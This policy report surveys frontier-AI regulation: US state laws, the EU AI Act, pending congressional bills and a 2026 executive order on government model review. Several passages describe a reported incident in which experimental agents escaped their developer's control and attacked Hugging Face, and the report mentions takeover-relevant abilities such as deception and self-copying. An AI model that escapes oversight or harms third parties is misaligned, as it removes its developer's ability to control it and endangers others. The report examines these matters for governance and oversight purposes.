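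Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald, though OpenAI has opposed mandatory audits in Massachusetts.

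The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

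These terms are stricter than the White House accord's, but the auditor only has to check whether the company has substantially complied with its legal duties, including following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe and has no power to stop the company. The audit requirement also doesn't take effect for more than a year, and by then the dangerous swarms Amodei warned of in September could already exist.

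### What a fine would cost

A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could receive one, which earns $500 million a year, and it is negligible for the largest developers.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. At that rate, it would take in California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, in about 40 minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about two hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion and would take in $1 million in about 80 seconds.

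An attorney general could claim several violations at once, for example a late report and a misleading statement about the same incident. But it would take more than 100 violations at $3 million each to equal the EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If breaking a rule brought a valuable model to market even a day sooner, the gain would far exceed the fine in any of the three states.

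The fines may still have some effect, because a public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could frighten customers and investors and help plaintiffs in other cases. However, the Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine and Wilson Sonsini, and New York's law has the same limit. Most enforcement therefore depends on an attorney general with the time, staff and political will to bring a case.

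Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, now regards them as a first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes them as transparency measures that suited a time when the risks were less clear, and calls for "more serious and binding regulation". The laws' sponsors seem to agree. In their statement calling for a joint slowdown, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

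### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators much more power than the American state laws do. It sets additional rules for any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and a developer can argue that a model trained with more does not pose such a risk.

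A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of revenue, even to a start-up with no sales.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules, and its powers increase in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
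2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
4. It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

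The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a demand up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million for OpenAI and about $12 billion for Alphabet. The Commission can impose these fines without first winning a lawsuit, although the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

Under the Act, the Commission can also open a dialogue with a developer before ordering it to do anything. If the developer offers to take specific safety measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A company that had accepted such a decision could not quietly rewrite its commitment a few months later, as it can under the American state laws.

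The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its own powers over general-purpose models.

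Those powers were four months old in early December, and the Commission does not seem to have used them to force a frontier model off the market. It may be reluctant to do so because European businesses use American models heavily, and because a withdrawal order could provoke a lawsuit and a trade dispute with Trump's administration, which has repeatedly attacked EU technology rules.

### Why European powers do not stop training elsewhere

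The AI Act applies when a developer puts a model on the EU market. It generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model from Europe, the company could still sell it to Americans, use it internally to speed up research, and train its successor in Texas.

In 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, Meta withheld from the EU some Llama models that could process images, while releasing them elsewhere. This reduced Europeans' access but did not slow the models' development.

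Europe still has some influence over development because it is a large market. Developers usually prefer to build one model for every country, so a safeguard required in Europe may also be included in the American version. A company that expected to lose European sales might also delay an expensive training run until it knew how to satisfy the Commission. Both effects depend on the company deciding that European revenue justifies the extra work or delay, and it might decide otherwise if it believed it was a few months from an unbeatable lead.

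The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, comes closer to restraining development than the powers to restrict or withdraw a product do. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

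Each company defines acceptable risk in its own framework. The Commission can examine how a company reached its conclusion, and a poor assessment could lead to a fine if the company breached the Act itself. The code is voluntary, and it doesn't give the Commission a way to halt a training run in the United States.

### The federal attack on state laws

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws relies on lawsuits and federal money.

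The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. The main arguments the order suggested were that a law unconstitutionally interferes with interstate commerce or that it conflicts with existing federal rules. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and the order told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

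The first major court fight was over Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, which the December order had criticised by name. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the law in April 2026. The law concerned decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, not catastrophic risk, so we can learn little from the case about how SB 53 would fare.

The interstate commerce argument against the three frontier laws looks fairly weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers must house pigs, although most of the pork it covered came from other states. California has a closer connection to frontier AI than to pork production, because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

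A free-speech challenge might be more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. California would reply that test results and security procedures are factual information about a product, like a safety label, and that courts are usually more lenient towards requirements to disclose such facts. The outcome is uncertain, and even a win for the developers might remove only the duties to publish and leave the duty to file confidential incident reports in place.

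The threat to withhold money also has legal problems. Congress controls federal spending, and courts generally require the conditions on a grant to be clear before a state accepts it. Congress approved the broadband money in 2021 for an unrelated purpose, so new conditions on it would be easy to challenge. But the threat could work even if it is unlawful, because a state might give way to avoid years of litigation.

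Trump's executive order did not deter New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following summer. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's, while Illinois will accept one only if it includes comparable outside audits. Some bills in Congress would displace state law, which would threaten these laws more directly than the executive order does.

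### The attorneys general go to court

State attorneys general have also used older laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Courts in cases like these would most likely order changes to the product, such as stronger protections for children, or more honest marketing. Such orders could make a release more expensive, but they would be unlikely to affect the training of the next model.

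California's suit differs in challenging how OpenAI develops models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena late that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

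The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

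OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since the attack. These may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is no longer necessary, particularly as OpenAI has already paused and rebuilt parts of its training system, but they are less convincing as a defence of what happened in July.

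The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal idea that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the whole community, such as pollution. Its title page does not cite SB 53, but the unfair competition law also covers business practices that are illegal under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Unlike SB 53, these older laws allow a judge to issue an injunction.

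An injunction could slow development. A judge might, for example, forbid OpenAI to train or test models with dangerous hacking abilities until an independent expert had approved the containment. That work would have to stop during the review, and the company could be in contempt of court if it continued. A judge could instead order something much milder, such as better monitoring and regular reports to the state, which would let training continue almost as before.

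Bonta would have to show why the narrower remedy was not enough. Judges are cautious about running a company's research, and an order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google and other developers free to continue. The case could also take years. A California nuisance suit against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. The state can ask for a temporary order much sooner, but would have to convince a judge that the danger was urgent and that OpenAI's own repairs had not removed it.

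## The bills before Congress

Some of the bills in Congress would let a federal official stop a training run, a power the state frontier laws do not grant. Most of them would have outsiders examine a developer's models and let the government step in if the danger is grave. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would instead prohibit superintelligence and halt advanced development until a new regulator had written rules. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

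### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the sponsors dropped the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research during seven weeks of revision.

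The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties depend on revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, theThresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold is much lower than the states' $500 million a year, so the bill would cover more start-ups that spend heavily and sell little. A laboratory with no product would still fall outside the "large" tier.

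Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the department, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The Illinois auditor does not have to make that judgment. The verifier would report at least every six months and would examine models in internal use as well as those on sale.

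"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This test could excuse a large risk if the expected benefits were large enough, and nobody can estimate either reliably. The developer is also the first to decide whether a model passes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would weigh its risks and benefits themselves, though it credited the bill for letting the government halt deployment afterwards.

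If the verifier found a weakness, it would recommend a fix. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on it. The bill does not make it an offence to ignore the recommendation, although the department could perhaps do so by regulation. The government would therefore have no general power to order fixes. But the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to make a company follow its own framework. California's SB 53 does not provide for such injunctions.

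The Secretary of Commerce could stop work in an emergency:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
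3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction going, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order with a full written finding, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a fresh finding each time.

The first two orders could together stop work for 135 days. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued. It could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's output, so a company could not avoid it by making a close copy.

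Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $36 million a day in 2025, so it could have afforded such a fine for a while. Its executives might worry more about prison, since anyone who wilfully broke an order could be sentenced to up to ten years. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties would carry a maximum fine of $1 million a day.

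The emergency power applies only in narrow circumstances, because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, since the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt. But to stop the company's work, the Secretary would have needed evidence of a much worse impending event. Rapid automation of AI research would not be enough by itself, so the power would be of little use for pacing AI development.

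Critics seem to have paid less attention to another weakness: the bill would let the department raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers could build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

### The bills of November and December

Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the plan "a floor –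 not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls these two the most comprehensive so far and Trahan's revision the least prescriptive of the three. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, though that requirement would not by itself cover research prototypes.

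An older Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would put testing in the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part in the department's tests, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require the model to pass the tests. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

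| Bill | Who tests | What the government could stop | Stronger state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer, then auditors and licensed verifiers whom it hires | Training, release or internal use, if a catastrophe is imminent | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Dangerous models | Survives |
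| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Survives |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Any release without approval | Survives |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Release by a developer that refuses testing | Survives |

Two narrower House bills also have sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce only voluntary guidelines for deploying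 AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

### What the companies proposed

In June Anthropic's chief executive asked for an agency that could block a model's release. By October his company was showing Congress a draft bill that was weaker than this. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

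Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The draft would also override some state laws.

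Safety advocates criticized the draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic replied that the bill contained the "sensible policies" it had been proposing since June. Within days of the leak, the company promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

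Involving a judge would make it harder for a president to use safety as a pretext to punish a company he disliked. But the judge would have to decide quickly, without technical staff, whether a risk was imminent, and most of the evidence would come from the developer. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the Secretary act first and the courts review the final order.

The plan Amodei published on 30 November is more ambitious than the leaked draft. It includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would have to apply to training and internal research, before release.

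CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. A weaker framework published in June 2026, apparently OpenAI's, would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's staffing. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

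Reviews by Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body might eventually become a condition of selling a model, which could give the body control over releases. His plan does not extend that condition to training, so of the three companies' proposals, only Amodei's November version would clearly let the government slow work on a model before it was finished.

### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining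 the US government.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence someone built. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

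The bill would pause advanced AI without waiting for an accident or failed test, and the pause would last until the new agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors present the pause as holding companies to their word, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all once promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

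The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could be long because it would last until an agency is ready. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A Senate that refused to confirm a director might prolong the pause for years. A president who disliked the pause could cut it short by appointing a friendly director who issued weak rules within weeks. The pause would make developers want a regulator as soon as possible, which is probably part of its appeal to the sponsors.

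### Could a regulator apply the definition?

The Sanders–Casar definition is broader than the usual one because it also covers AI that only matches human ability, which is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban might have applied to a product already on sale.

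A court would first have to decide which humans to compare the model with. A model may write better code than most programmers and fail at a task that a child finds easy. The summary does not state whether the standard is an average adult or an expert in each field, or how many tasks make a "broad range". Congress could fix much of this by naming a set of tests and a passing score. But developers could then train models to evade them, and the agency would have to keep replacing the tests.

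The wording about disempowering humanity is harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether an AI would succeed in doing it. An agency could test whether an AI has the abilities a takeover would need, such as hacking, deception and copying itself to other computers, but someone would still have to judge how much of each ability would be enough for a takeover.

The difficulty is greater before a model exists. Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger training run will reduce a model's prediction errors, but they are much less able to forecast which abilities will appear. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal law because it required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and guess whether it was risky enough. A prosecution over a half-trained model could face a similar objection. The Court was more comfortable judging the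 risk of real conduct, so a case about a finished model that experts had tested would have a better chance.

Intent might be easier to prove than capability. A company that announced it was building superintelligence, and raised money and hired staff to do so, would give prosecutors plenty of evidence of it. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

The agency would need something it could measure during training to stand in for the definition. It might require permission for training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and tests at fixed intervals during the runs it allowed. The pause would need a similar threshold, because the sponsors' summary doesn't define "advanced" AI. A compute limit would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with less compute, but a company could know in advance whether it was breaking the law.

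### How far the bills got

A House bill normally goes first to the committee responsible for its subject. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. The majority's leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor, where it needs a simple majority. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate, and both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law.

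None of the AI safety bills got far in Congress in 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record showed no further action by September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that month that no bill had nearly enough support. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban without releasing its full text. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft in early December, and the MONITOR Act had just appeared.

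Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was writing a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but they had not published it by mid-September. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. A draft from Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

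Bills that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. If the calendar is too crowded for a separate vote, sponsors can try to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill. Members had already tried to add chip limits and an antitrust exemption to that bill.

### Why they stalled

Preemption divided supporters of a federal law more than any other issue. The June draft would have displaced state rules on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data and "federalized" the three states' frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from industry, civil society and labour. The Institute for Law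 & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July bill narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the bill, according to Capitol Releases. But these three subjects are the main ones covered by the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as targets. The July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would have been permanent.

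On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By December none of the three leading bills displaced stronger state law, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift.

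Many companies and Republicans want a federal law chiefly to replace the patchwork of state laws, so a bill that leaves those laws in place offers them much less. Maloy is an exception because she wants Utah to be able to write its own safeguards.

Rivalry between committees also slows legislation. The bills would give the main role to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a new department, and different committees oversee each of these. Trahan argued for Commerce because its work would happen "out in the open" instead of inside the national security agencies. The two parties were also working separately within the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was helping with Thune's bill, while its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, was not part of the talks. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

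The White House rejected new legislation in September, which made the bills harder to pass. Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill that their president called unnecessary. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

Johnson's argument is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause, which would stop every American developer until an agency was built, while Chinese companies carried on. It is a much weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, because an emergency order under that bill would restrict a particular model that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the developer's competitors could keep working. It is hard to see how releasing such a model would help the United States against China.

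### Asking for rules while lobbying against them

Alex Bores complained that technology companies ask for rules while their lobbyists fight them, based on OpenAI's effort against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts. But OpenAI supported the Illinois law, so it does not seem to oppose every audit requirement. It usually responds to state bills by saying that one national standard would be better than fifty state ones.

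OpenAI has said before that the federal government should regulate AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. It argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. No such federal law was close to passing in either year, which makes the argument less convincing.

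Anthropic's record is different but not faultless. It backed the three state laws, but its later leaked draft would have displaced some state AI laws and required the government to go to court before blocking a model. The company replied that the draft followed its published framework. That answers the charge that it was secretly reversing itself, but does not explain why it wanted the government to have a weaker power to block models than two House members had already proposed.

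Some of the largest sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. When Bores ran for Congress, the fund made him its first target. OpenAI says it does not pay for the fund and that Brockman's donations are personal.

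Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides, though unequally. Such a fund can influence members of Congress whose races it never enters, because they can see what it spent against other candidates.

### Whether rules would protect the biggest companies

Critics of the developers' requests worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. A company with billions in revenue could easily absorb compliance costs that might put a start-up out of business. Leading developers could also help write any required tests, and might choose ones that their own models already pass.

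The FRONTIER Act addresses concerns about cost mainly through its thresholds. Only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would need a licensed verifier. If verification cost $50 million a year, which is a generous guess, the three-year total would be 1.5% of that minimum spending. Universities and small start-ups train models with far less than 10^26 FLOP, so they would owe nothing.

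The objection is stronger against other bills. Under the MONITOR Act, a new company with a frontier model would have to wait for approval, and a delay of several months could ruin the company while an established rival kept earning money from its existing products. The AI Kill Switch Act would be a problem for developers who publish model weights, since they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Congress could shorten the wait for approval by giving the regulator a deadline and enough staff to meet it, but it has no similar remedy for published weights.

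Developers can also capture the verifiers who inspect their models. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each developer hires its own verifier, so a verifier known for being strict might get fewer clients. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for their ratings. The bill lets the department revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be unsafe. But it also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of their better reasons to be careful. The conflict of interest would be much smaller if the department assigned verifiers and paid them from a fee on developers.

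Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, observed that when a regulated company writes the rules, it tends to set requirements it can meet. Anthropic's draft is a fair example. That is a good reason for Congress to write its own definitions and tests, but not to go without tests.

### What could pass from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers, so the committees can hold hearings and send bills to the floor without Republican consent. Cantwell is in line to lead Senate Commerce. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. A version of the FRONTIER or SAFE AI Act could probably pass the House in 2027 if House Democrats voted together.

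The early count of 53 Democratic seats in the Senate leaves the party seven short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Seven Republicans could plausibly support a bill on testing and incident reports, given Hawley's views and Thune's work with Klobuchar. Overriding a veto would take many more, about 70 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators if every member voted and every Democrat agreed. At least six House Republicans have sponsored the FRONTIER, SAFE AI, AI Kill Switch or Stop Rogue AI bills. The new Congress ends on 3 January 2029, 17 days before Trump's term does, so waiting for another president will not help its bills.

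A bill therefore needs Trump to sign it or at least not veto it. He might accept a testing programme that made his administration's existing arrangements permanent, especially as part of a defence bill he wanted for other reasons. Democrats might have to give up some state powers in return, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September would fight that. An emergency power to stop a model looks less likely, though another serious incident could change this quickly. The MONITOR Act's licences would be harder still to pass, and the Sanders–Casar ban has almost no chance before 2029.

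Even if a bill passed, its requirements on developers would take effect slowly. If Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, safety frameworks and audits would be due a year later. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due at the end of December 2027, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier, so mandatory verification might not begin until 2029. The text sets no delay for the emergency power. The Secretary could use it from the day the bill became law, but at first without the verifiers who are meant to warn of danger.

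## Government review and emergency powers without a new statute

In June 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models and interfering with their sale, without any new law. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. By the end of the month, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

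### The executive order of 2 June

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), imposes no duties on developers, so its review is voluntary for them.

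The order covers models based on their hacking ability. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets that threshold after consulting other officials. A model's training compute, usefulness for making biological weapons and ability to improve itself are not criteria. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot tell which models qualify, and developers see the results only where the agencies think it appropriate.

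The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department. The order does not assign any one of them to test a particular model. They had until 1 August to produce the tests and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

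The order sets no penalty for a company that declines and no consequence for a model that does badly on the tests. The tests only determine whether a model is covered, and a covered model does not have to pass anything before release. The access period depends on a planned release, so a developer would have no date for handing over a research prototype it meant to keep in-house, like one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

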